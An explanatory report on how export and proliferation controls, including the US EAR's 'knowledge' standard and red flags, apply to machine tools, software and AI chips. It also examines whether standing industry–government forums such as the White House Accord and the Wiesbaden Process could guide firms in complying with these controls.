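# Industry–government forums for implementing export and proliferation controls on AI

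## What export and proliferation controls require of a company

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or supplies them to certain users. They cover weapons, but much of the difficulty comes from dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. These include machine tools, chemicals, lasers, encryption software and, more recently, the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). "Proliferation control" is a broader term for any measure meant to stop dangerous weapons or capabilities from spreading.

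Under export and proliferation controls, an exporter's own staff decide how to classify a product, who the customer is and whether to apply for permission. Officials and industry therefore often meet in standing bodies, or implementation forums, to work out how firms should follow existing controls. These forums produce definitions, warning signs and model procedures, none of which is binding. Whether such a forum could help with AI depends on what firms must decide under the law, and how often the law is unclear about those decisions.

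### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules for dual-use items. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item inside the United States, every US-origin item anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain US parts or come from plants that depend on US technology. Not every item within that scope needs a licence, but the company has to find out whether its item does.

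An export is a shipment or transmission out of the country in any manner, including by email. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, so it can require permission even if the item never moves.

A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, even though nothing crosses a border. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting a visiting engineer inspect equipment if the inspection reveals controlled technology. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

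### Lists, end uses and permission

A list-based control applies to items that match a technical description on an official list. The US list is the Commerce Control List, and each of its entries has a classification number. Items that fall under the EAR but match no entry are labeled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

An end-use control, which officials also call a "catch-all", applies because of who will use an item or what they will use it for, whatever its technical description. Tongele, Johnson and colleagues write in *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides, that the control is triggered when the exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited use or user, or when BIS informs the exporter of one by letter or through a public list. The catch-alls for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons cover every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods.

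Japan also has both list controls and catch-all controls. METI's *Security Export Control Guidance [Introduction]* (2025), which Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry wrote mainly for small and medium-sized firms, explains that the list controls apply to all destinations. The catch-all for weapons of mass destruction covers nearly everything else, apart from food, timber and the like, but exempts exports to 27 countries with strict controls of their own. Under this catch-all, an exporter needs a licence if the minister notifies it or if it concludes that the end use or end user meets the conditions, so in both countries part of the law depends on a company's judgement about its customer.

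The control lists come largely from four multilateral regimes: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods). METI counted between 35 and 48 participating countries in each at the end of 2024. Members agree the lists by consensus and each state then applies them in its own law, unlike UN Security Council resolution 1540, which binds all states. The University of Liège's export-control newsletter (2026) records a June plenary of the Australia Group and an updated list of chemical equipment. This shows that the group was still working in 2026, but it is only weak evidence that the other three were. Consensus gives every member a veto. The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes both Russia and China, according to BIS's membership list, so its agreement on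 a contested technology needs the consent of states that are targets of US controls. Countries also update their national lists at different times. Japan added advanced lithography machines for chipmaking in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September 2024, according to BIS. A firm that sells in several countries therefore cannot assume that one classification will apply in all of them.

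A licence is an authorisation that BIS issues for a particular export or other regulated activity. A licence exception is a standing authorisation in the regulations that lets an exporter who meets its conditions go ahead without applying for the licence the item would otherwise need. If neither is necessary, the exporter enters "NLR", for "no license required", on its export filing. BIS also publishes policies on how it will review classes of licence applications, and these can change quickly. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

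The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter names the items and the users or uses for which the company now needs a licence, and BIS does not have to issue a public rule with it. Under the 2001 nuclear rules, BIS's predecessor, BXA, could already notify an individual exporter of such a requirement if it saw an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. BIS says that under the current rules for foreign-made items, officials may even give the notice orally if a signed version follows within two working days. Not receiving a letter does not excuse a company from complying with other licence requirements. In June 2026, an "is informed" letter restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models.

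### What a company "knows"

Many of these duties depend on "knowledge", which BIS defines to include awareness of a "high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, as well as positive knowledge. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of known facts. The test is aimed at wilful blindness, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog at New York University. This definition has been part of the EAR since 1996, and US anti-bribery law has used the same one since 1988 to deal with companies that pay bribes through agents and avoid asking about it.

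To help firms apply the test, BIS publishes "Know Your Customer" guidance and a list of red flags, which numbered 29 in January 2026. A red flag is a circumstance that should make an exporter suspicious, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, or a buyer declining the installation and training that normally come with a machine. If no red flag comes to a firm's attention, BIS accepts that the firm may rely on what the customer tells it and need not investigate further unless a specific rule requires it. If one does, the firm has to ask questions and weigh the answers. It can proceed if they explain the red flag; otherwise, it should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS.

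The guidance also warns against "self-blinding". A company may not tell its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing the end use, and BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. A single employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. Penalties can be large. The University of Liège newsletter lists one of $36 million, announced in June 2026, against the German manufacturer Bosch over shipments to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

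### A machine tool

Suppose a company in Ohio wants to sell a computer-controlled milling machine to a parts maker in China. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* gives exporters a sequence of questions and a flow chart for such sales.

The company's engineers first classify the machine by comparing its performance with the entries on the control list. The exact figures matter because machine tools have long been a concern of export control (METI places numerically controlled ones among its nuclear-related goods). Suppose this machine falls short of the strictest entries and belongs in one of two less strict ones, 2B991 or 2B992. If the engineers are unsure, they can ask BIS for a formal classification.

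Even if the list alone requires no licence for China, a company may still need one, depending on the buyer and the intended use. Tongele and colleagues include both entries among the goods that need a licence when they are going to a military end use or end user in China and four other countries.

The company first screens the name of every party to the deal against the Entity List, which covers parties that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy. It also checks the Military End-User List and the Unverified List, which covers parties on whom BIS could not complete a check. If the buyer is on the Unverified List, the company cannot use a licence exception and must get a signed statement about the end use.

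A clean screening result is helpful but not conclusive. According to the slides, the Military End-User List has 57 entries, all in China, and is not exhaustive. The definition of military end use is also broad. It includes supporting the maintenance or repair of a military item, so repairing parts for an air force would count even if the workshop looks civilian.

Suppose the buyer declines installation and gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. Both are on BIS's list of red flags. The company asks about them, and the buyer replies that it has its own installers but is vague about where the machine will go. The prudent course is then to apply for a licence or decline the sale.

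A licence application describes the item, the parties and the intended use, with supporting documents, and the law prohibits misstating or concealing material facts. If BIS intends to refuse, it explains why in a letter, and the applicant has 45 days to persuade it otherwise. Afterwards the company keeps records of how it classified the machine, the screening results, the buyer's answers, the licence and the shipping papers. These records may be useful years later. For example, if the buyer asks for a repair, the technician may find that a third party has altered the machine for a more advanced purpose, which is a new red flag.

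Firms that regularly export turn this routine into an internal compliance programme, a set of standing procedures for classification, screening, licensing and record-keeping. METI's advice centres on classification, transaction screening and shipping control. It also recommends assigned roles, staff training and audits. METI notes that some of its recommendations go beyond what the law requires.

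None of these steps is easy, but each deals with something specific: one machine with measurable properties, one buyer with an address, or a point before shipment when someone can still stop it.

### A software download

Let the same company put a program for designing machine parts on its website. The steps are the same on paper.

Even deciding whether the EAR applies is harder than before. Software is generally outside the EAR if the company has "published" it, meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A free download whose terms forbid copying may not meet that test. BIS applies extra conditions before it treats software containing encryption as published.

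Next, the company must determine whether and when an export takes place. A transmission from Ohio to a computer in Shanghai is an export. A download by a Chinese citizen in Chicago can be a deemed export if she receives controlled source code, but not if she receives only object code. Merely making certain encryption software available to people abroad counts as an export unless the company takes precautions against unauthorised transfers. Storing software on a foreign server is not an export if the company encrypts it end to end to an approved standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intentionally keep it in a country under US arms restrictions.

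A company may have to classify the same software more than once. Unlike a milling machine, which leaves the factory with a fixed specification, a program may change every week, and BIS notes that new or altered features can affect an item's classification. The company could review every release, which is slow, or only the releases that seem important, which requires deciding in advance which changes count as important.

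The analogy is weakest for screening. A website may have only a user's email address and network address, and neither proves who or where the person is. For some encryption products, BIS prescribes checking the requesting system for foreign government domains, displaying a notice about export controls, and making the user confirm that no government will use the software. The general red flags help less, because four of the first twelve concern delivery dates, freight forwarders, shipping routes and packaging, which do not meaningfully apply to downloads.

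The guidance is hard to apply to a business that collects little information. A firm must inquire when red flags reach it in the normal course of business, but a download page that requires no information from users will seldom produce any. The prohibition on self-blinding covers cutting off information that would otherwise have arrived. The written guidance leaves unclear whether the prohibition also covers a seller that never asked for information.

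A company applying for a licence must also be able to describe the transaction. It can do this for one large customer, but hardly for ten thousand strangers. With that many users, it will in practice look for a licence exception, restrict where the program is available, or conclude that it needs no licence. Its records will be server logs, which show that a transfer took place but not what the user did next.

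A licence key, the code that lets a customer run a program, has the same export classification as the program. If the customer is later added to the Entity List and the program now needs an export licence for that customer, a renewal key needs one too. The company's obligations therefore continue for as long as it renews access, so checking the customer only at the time of sale is not enough.

### Knowing the law and not knowing what to do

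Export rules are hard to apply to software partly because their definitions were developed for shipments, but firms that ship physical goods also face uncertainty, for example over who owns a customer. In September 2025, a BIS rule called the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to foreign firms that those companies own by half or more. BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 and scheduled its return for 10 November 2026. During the suspension, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company was not itself restricted, but the law firm Blank Rome told its clients that BIS still cautioned exporters to look for red flags when dealing with one. An export manager who understood this position could still be unsure whether to ship.

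Companies have asked for help with this, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) attributes its new procedures to requests from the public. The procedures were meant for chip foundries and for the firms that package and test chips, which may be several transactions away from the final user.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires a supplier to obtain a licence if it has knowledge that its advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is measured in total processing performance, a unit of chip capacity. BIS expects the supplier to show that it lacked such knowledge by keeping records of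 the data centre's checks on its own customers. This reverses the usual starting point, in which an exporter that has seen no red flag may take the buyer's word. The rule also requires a licence for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A supplier can start from an address to apply this second requirement, but the first requires it to judge whether the data centre's screening was good enough, and the "knowledge" standard does not specify how many documents are enough.

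A firm can ask BIS for an advisory opinion and sometimes get a usable answer. For example, one of the red flags concerns a factory physically connected to an advanced chip plant, and a BIS opinion about the plant's technology can resolve it. But each opinion addresses one set of facts, and a company with thousands of users or weekly releases cannot ask BIS about every case. It needs general advice that it can build into its procedures.

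Following general advice does not guarantee a company protection from liability. BIS (2004) proposed to include the red flags in a safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect any company that took them, and to delete the sentence "This guidance does not change or interpret the EAR". The sentence was still in the guidance in January 2026. Following every step gives a company a good argument in its defence, and ignoring the guidance may help to prove that it had "knowledge".

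## What counts as a standing, non-binding forum

A company that needs general advice on an export control can read what the regulator publishes, pay a lawyer, ask its trade association, or go to a meeting where officials and other firms discuss the problem. Only the meeting could be an implementation forum, and plenty of meetings do not qualify either. A body is an implementation forum if it meets four conditions:

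- It meets regularly.
- Officials and several firms sit in it together.
- Its output binds nobody.
- It works on how to follow controls and leaves to others the question of whether to have them.

No statute contains this definition, but it is useful because each condition enables something compliance staff need. Several AI bodies active in 2026 meet only two or three of the four conditions and are easy to mistake for bodies that meet them all.

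### Why the conditions matter

Advice on export rules goes out of date quickly. For example, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule within two months of issuing it, which changed the right advice about subsidiaries of listed companies. A body that meets regularly can revise its advice, but a document that companies sign once stays the same. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government in July 2023. Where these commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released. Within a few years, nearly every new model from a large developer exceeded that threshold, so it no longer singled out the most dangerous systems.

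A forum needs both officials and firms because each knows things the other doesn't. Officials know how they read a rule and which smuggling routes worry them, and firms know what a salesperson sees when an order arrives. Officials working without firms tend to write warning signs that do not fit the business, as with the red flags for downloads. Firms can agree on excellent procedures among themselves and still not know whether BIS would accept them. The US technical advisory committees are designed to address this by having company engineers sit with government members. A forum also needs several firms, since advice that one company obtains for itself will fit that company, and its competitors may never hear of it.

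Keeping a forum's output non-binding encourages candour. A compliance manager is more likely to admit that her firm cannot identify its resellers' customers if the admission will not soon lead to a new legal duty. Officials can also try out a draft definition and drop it if it proves unworkable. The protection is partial, because an official who hears of a possible violation can still pass it to investigators. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the same worry in cybersecurity. In November 2026, officials were looking for ways to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law already protected some sharing of threat information, but it was due to expire the following month. If a body's output is binding, its members will bargain over every word, and outsiders can reasonably demand lawmaking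 procedures.

The last condition keeps the two sides working on a problem they share. An exporter and a licensing officer both want to avoid an unlawful sale, but they may disagree completely about whether the sale should be unlawful. If the forum debates that question too, firms can use every practical difficulty as an argument for repeal, and officials have reason to discount what firms tell them.

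The boundary between "how" and "whether" is blurry. A forum can discuss how many of a data centre's customer records a supplier should keep under the November 2026 rule, but whether the rule's threshold for computing power is too low is for lawmakers and regulators to decide. A workable test is whether firms could act on the advice without a change to the regulation's text. The test misses some cases, because a firm that wants a weaker control can seek it through details such as a lenient reading of "knowledge", which can narrow the control as much as an amendment would.

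### Public comment, lobbying and other neighbours

Public comment on a draft rule lets officials hear from industry, but it is not a standing forum. The comments come in separately, and the process normally ends when the agency issues the final rule, which is when most questions about following it begin. In export control, a rule can also take effect before the agency has settled the final text, as BIS's November interim final rule did. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report, cites press coverage of the rule from 16 November, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November. That left companies three days to comply, too little time for a comment letter to be much help. The law firm also warned that chip designers based in some countries, including Israel, would face immediate disruption unless they already had approved status.

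Trade associations often write good compliance manuals, but their job is to represent their member firms. Lobbying concerns what the law should be. For example, The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has pushed for export controls on US technology, including a new measure to limit China's access to chips. In an implementation forum, officials would instead ask Anthropic how it checks its customers. The same employees may well handle both lobbying and implementation, which is one reason to keep the agendas separate.

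A licence negotiation is not a standing, non-binding forum, although officials and a firm discuss how to follow a control. Only one firm takes part, and because the talks are confidential, other exporters learn nothing from them. The result is also binding, since BIS can attach conditions to the licence.

An industry code is a set of standards that firms accept voluntarily, sometimes with a government or a public figure as host. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at a reception attended by executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The National describes them as industry-backed guidelines that are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. One principle, that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", is too general to use in deciding whether to give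 a particular customer access.

The "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026 is harder to classify, because governments signed it too. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies among its backers. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong, though BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce this. Such a declaration remains a code until its signatories start meeting to discuss how to carry it out.

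### Four AI bodies against the definition

Four US arrangements resemble an implementation forum because they bring AI companies together with each other or with the government, but none meets every condition.

| Arrangement | Meets regularly | Officials and several firms sit together | Binds nobody | Works on how to follow controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No, only firms are members | Yes | No, it works on AI safety practice |
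| CAISI's agreements with developers | Continuing contact | No, one developer per agreement | Yes | No, officials evaluate models |
| American AI Exports Program consortia | Standing teams | No, officials select them | No new duties, but selection brings benefits | No, the purpose is to sell |
| White House Accord | Yes, under its text | In part, since officials met the signatories in December 2026 | Yes | In part, for the companies' own commitments |

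**The Frontier Model Forum** dates from 2023. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* says that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it shortly after making their commitments to the White House. Its founding aims include identifying good safety practices and sharing knowledge with governments, so officials receive some of its work without being members. Nobody at its meetings has the authority to tell an engineer whether a certain customer check would satisfy BIS. It is a trade association under the distinctions above, though it has an unusual interest in research.

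**The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements with AI developers that let the government evaluate models before their public release and receive information from the developers afterwards, according to a summary of NIST's own language on the website Tech Jack Solutions. Participation is voluntary. The early agreements date from 2024, and later ones added more developers.

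These agreements give officials regular contact with most of the leading developers, which is a large part of what a forum needs. But each agreement connects only one developer with the government, so two companies with the same difficulty find out only if CAISI tells them. CAISI's tests, such as a test of Anthropic's safeguards, produce evidence about what a model can do or how well its protections hold. That evidence might persuade a regulator to adopt a control, but companies cannot learn from it how to comply. CAISI could probably host a forum more easily than BIS could, because it has technical staff and does not prosecute anyone, but it could not speak for BIS on what the export rules mean.

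**The American AI Exports Program** organises firms into consortia that sell complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips and servers to data systems, models, security and applications. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, an "anchor member" leads each consortium and submits its proposal, and the Secretary of Commerce decides, after consulting other departments, whether the proposal serves the national interest. Foreign firms may join unless they are from China or under Chinese ownership or control. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that in November 2026 Commerce chose 33 consortia, led by 19 different anchor companies, from 78 applications. Commerce also announced a second route, opening on 30 November, for groups that form around one overseas deal.

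A consortium in the AI Exports Program is trying to make sales, and officials are its counterparties. Export control does come up, because Commerce considers each proposal's "export control, end use, cybersecurity" arrangements when it decides, but that part of the process is close to a licence negotiation. Selected groups may also get priority review of their licence applications, introductions to foreign governments and referrals for federal finance. These benefits give firms a commercial reason to present their compliance procedures as finished, whereas a forum works best when firms bring the parts that do not work. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If they are right, the programme also has little leverage over compliance.

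The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to a standing, non-binding forum. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; an internal team is to check that the monitoring works; an outside auditor is to assess it independently; and a board committee is to oversee all of this.

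The Accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* quotes its promise that participating companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The companies have substantive work to do at these meetings because the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*.

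As written, this clause describes companies meeting each other. But on 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines they set. By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for those controls, and it would aim for its board committee to meet to review compliance.

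The Accord's discussions of deadlines, auditors and minimum standards are typical of an implementation forum, but they have no outside rule behind them. When a firm asks BIS whether its screening is adequate, the answer can be judged against a regulation. A signatory to the Accord that hires a weak auditor has broken no regulation, so officials can only express disappointment. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues for this reason that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The Accord also deals mostly with how companies supervise their own models. It overlaps with proliferation control where it covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it does not specify which foreign customers a firm may supply.

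### Bodies founded since October 2026

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult AI companies, along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a group led by four officials. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, it planned a report on AI risks and did not discuss new rules.

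Companies speak to the Force but are not members, so it fails the membership test. Its main task is also to decide what policy should be. Two of its projects are more promising. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. If that group keeps meeting the signatories, as task-force members did on 3 December, it will meet every criterion except the need for an existing control. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which AI developers would report breaches and other incidents, and by 12 November he had described progress on national standards for it. Once the standards exist, a forum could answer developers' many questions about what counts as an incident and how soon to report it.

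*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a proposal by the three companies for a body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine them. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), they now intend to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027. Clayton may allow such a body, judging by *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Without government officials, it would not be an implementation forum, and if it acquired powers like FINRA's, its output would also bind its members.

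The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists the members, which are all parts of the department and include the FBI and the National Security Division. The task force is an enforcement body, relevant here mainly because it will write guidance.

### Does following guidance protect a firm?

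A company can violate a regulation but not the guidance about it. The effect of guidance therefore depends on what the regulation requires the government to prove, which differs between types of control.

Under the November rule, the destination alone means a distributor needs a licence to sell servers with advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia, unless an exception applies. If it ships without a required licence, it can face a civil penalty even if it checked the customer carefully. A federal appeals court held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules.

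If the data centre were in Norway instead, the rule's licence requirement would depend on the distributor's "knowledge" of whom the data centre serves, so the checks would directly affect liability. A distributor that followed the published advice, asked the recommended questions and kept a record of the plausible answers it received would have good evidence that it lacked knowledge, though BIS could still argue that the answers should have worried it.

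Good procedures also help a firm after a violation. BIS's penalty guidelines count the quality of its compliance programme as a factor in setting the penalty. Criminal liability requires wilfulness, which is hard to show against a company that sincerely tried to follow official advice.

Guidance from a forum protects a firm less than guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself. An official's remark at a meeting does not commit the agency, and a handbook written jointly with industry has only as much authority as BIS chooses to give it. If BIS publishes the handbook under its own name, prosecutors will find it awkward to punish someone for following it. Otherwise, a firm that follows the handbook is relying on an informed opinion.

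### Ignoring guidance as evidence of knowledge

To prove knowledge, BIS would need to show more than a failure to follow guidance. It would have to connect the guidance with facts about the sale. Suppose officials have told a forum that smugglers often order servers through newly registered companies with no website, and a member then ships an order to such a company without asking any questions. The guidance is evidence that the member understood what the order might mean, and the failure to ask looks like wilful avoidance. If the order had shown none of these signs, the guidance would prove very little.

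A participant hears about new evasion methods early but cannot later claim not to have known about them. This gives companies an incentive to stay away, especially those that would rather not look closely at their customers. Staying away is usually a mistake, however, because published guidance can also make it hard for firms that never attend to claim ignorance, and firms that attend can at least ask what the guidance means.

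Justice Department guidance may add to the pressure. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's task force will develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on evaluating compliance measures. Prosecutors who evaluate a company's measures need something to compare them with, and standards its competitors have already agreed to are an obvious choice. Prosecutors could then judge a developer's conduct against voluntary practices, perhaps including those under the Accord.

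### How guidance hardens into a rule

The most direct way to make the guidance binding is for a regulator or legislature to copy it into law. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments intended them to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The Accord similarly suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". One bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require independent audits of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. If Congress passed it, something close to the Accord's third layer would become compulsory.

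Guidance can also gain practical force while remaining formally voluntary. BIS can make a recommended procedure a condition of a licence. Commerce weighs "standards alignment" when it selects export consortia, so following a voluntary standard can become a requirement for faster licensing. The November rule went further by making records of a data centre's customer checks part of a supplier's defence.

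Informal statements can also soften a rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence worldwide for advanced chips. The government later announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. In between, most exporters could sensibly rely on the announcement, but it had not changed the law, and the government could have withdrawn it far more easily than it could have written a new rule.

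### Regulation without procedure

Critics of non-binding guidance object that it lets officials regulate without going through formal rulemaking. An American agency that wants a binding rule must normally publish a draft, consider comments, explain its choice and defend it in court. If every firm follows the guidance because it fears the consequences of ignoring it, the agency gets the same obedience without those steps, and small firms and the public, who were not at the forum's meetings, have no say. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this complaint in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), when it set aside environmental guidance that the agency was treating as binding in practice.

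The government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI models has attracted the same criticism. It rests on a June 2026 executive order that, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), offers developers of "covered frontier models" new ways to collaborate with federal agencies. The framework was confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, urged him to publish it. Tech Policy Press compared the framework unfavourably with chip controls, whose public performance measures let companies work out whether the controls apply to them. It suggested that officials could publish the capability level that triggers a review while keeping their detailed tests classified.

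Defenders of guidance can reply that it leaves a company free to comply in another way, provided officials really do accept alternatives. They can also point out that the procedure guidance is accused of evading often doesn't apply in this field, because Congress exempted most of BIS's export-control work from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A forum therefore gives firms a hearing that the law does not otherwise require. Leaving a vague standard such as "knowledge" unexplained is also hardly fairer, since companies will then learn what it means from penalties, one case at a time.

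The reply is convincing when BIS publishes, dates and revises the guidance and states clearly that other methods of compliance are acceptable. It is much weaker for a confidential framework, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat it as optional. Closed discussion is probably necessary when firms describe their own weaknesses or officials describe smuggling methods, but there is seldom a good reason to withhold the resulting advice from companies that must follow the same law.

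## International forums: the Wiesbaden Process and the Pall Mall Process

BIS can explain how it interprets American rules, but an international forum has no single law to explain. The companies attending answer to different regulators, no official can speak for another country, and any written advice has to apply in many countries at once. Two forums already work under these constraints. In the Wiesbaden Process, Germany has brought exporters and officials together since 2012 to discuss how to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to restrain the trade in commercial hacking tools.

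### What the Security Council asked of states

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540 in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their delivery systems and related materials away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. It requires every UN member to adopt and enforce effective laws for this purpose, including export controls. The resolution places no direct duties on companies and affects them only through their own governments' laws, a gap that participants at the first Wiesbaden conference called the "missing link".

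In paragraph 8(d) of the resolution, the Council called on states to find appropriate ways to work with industry and the public and to inform them of their obligations under these laws. A ministry can inform exporters with a leaflet, but working with them also requires listening to them. The paragraph lets each state decide how and how often to do this.

The Security Council's 1540 Committee monitors how states carry out resolution 1540. In paragraph 12 of resolution 1977 (2011), the Council encouraged the Committee to draw on outside expertise, including the private sector's, when it collects effective practices and prepares guidance. The Committee does this at its own discretion and, where appropriate, with the consent of the expert's government, so companies have no right to a hearing. In resolution 2663 (2022), the Council asked the Committee to keep taking part in outreach events, to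 which industry and academia may be invited, and to focus those events more on particular themes and regions.

### How the Wiesbaden Process grew

Germany and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) held the first conference in Wiesbaden, near Frankfurt, from 23 to 25 April 2012. It was the 1540 Committee's most direct contact with industry up to that time. About 80 people attended the opening, according to UNODA's *Summary Report*, and more than 20 of them represented industry associations, through which the organisers could reach several thousand companies. Some of the associations were from the nuclear, chemical, biological and aerospace industries. Others represented banks, transport firms and port authorities, which may never make a controlled item but handle the money and the cargo.

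The conference also exposed a divide between large and smaller firms that has been a problem for the process ever since. Large manufacturers gave impressive presentations about their export-control departments, which are in daily contact with licensing officials. Small and medium-sized firms rely far more on their associations and outside help, and are much harder to bring to a conference.

The 2013 conference dealt with biosecurity, the 2014 one with how companies organise compliance, and the 2015 one with recommendations for the 1540 Committee. Germany's 2022 account of the process, *Cooperation and Coordination between the Private Sector and the Regulators*, covers the next two conferences, on due diligence, supply chains and internal compliance in 2017 and on finance, research and simplified licensing procedures in 2019. The pandemic then interrupted the series. The 1540 Committee's *Information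 Note* records that the seventh conference, in February 2023, had 82 participants, including officials from 21 countries, and spent much of its time reviewing the previous ten years.

Attendance has hardly changed in that time. Germany and its partners widened the process mainly through regional conferences in Seoul (2016 and 2018), Mexico City (2017), New Delhi (2018) and Livingstone, Zambia (2019). A regional meeting can focus on local problems, and attending one costs a small local exporter less than travelling to Germany.

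At a session in 2019, academics said screening was the hardest part of compliance for them, because a publication or a lecture has no particular end user to check. Universities also employ many foreign nationals, and their staff are less used to top-down instructions than a manufacturer's staff. The participants asked for guidance in language familiar to academics. In 2023 Germany announced a separate process for universities, the "Erlangen Project", also known as the Erlangen Initiative, with an opening event planned for The Hague that May and an international conference in Germany in the autumn.

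### One cycle: the 2015 conference

The 2015 conference is a good one to follow from start to finish because Germany sent the results to the UN Security Council, which published them. The *Letter dated 14 March 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Germany* (2016) contains a report of the meeting, three resulting papers and a list of participants.

The German government and UNODA convened the conference in Wiesbaden on 19 and 20 November 2015. The German licensing office, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, handled the logistics and contributed to the content. South Korea, the United States and the European Union helped fund the conference.

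About 70 people attended, most of them from companies and industry associations. The participant list includes 23 such organisations, among them Airbus Defence and Space, Siemens, Rolls-Royce, Infineon, DHL and an association of public banks, but no large software or cloud company. Six governments sent officials, as did Interpol, the World Customs Organization and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

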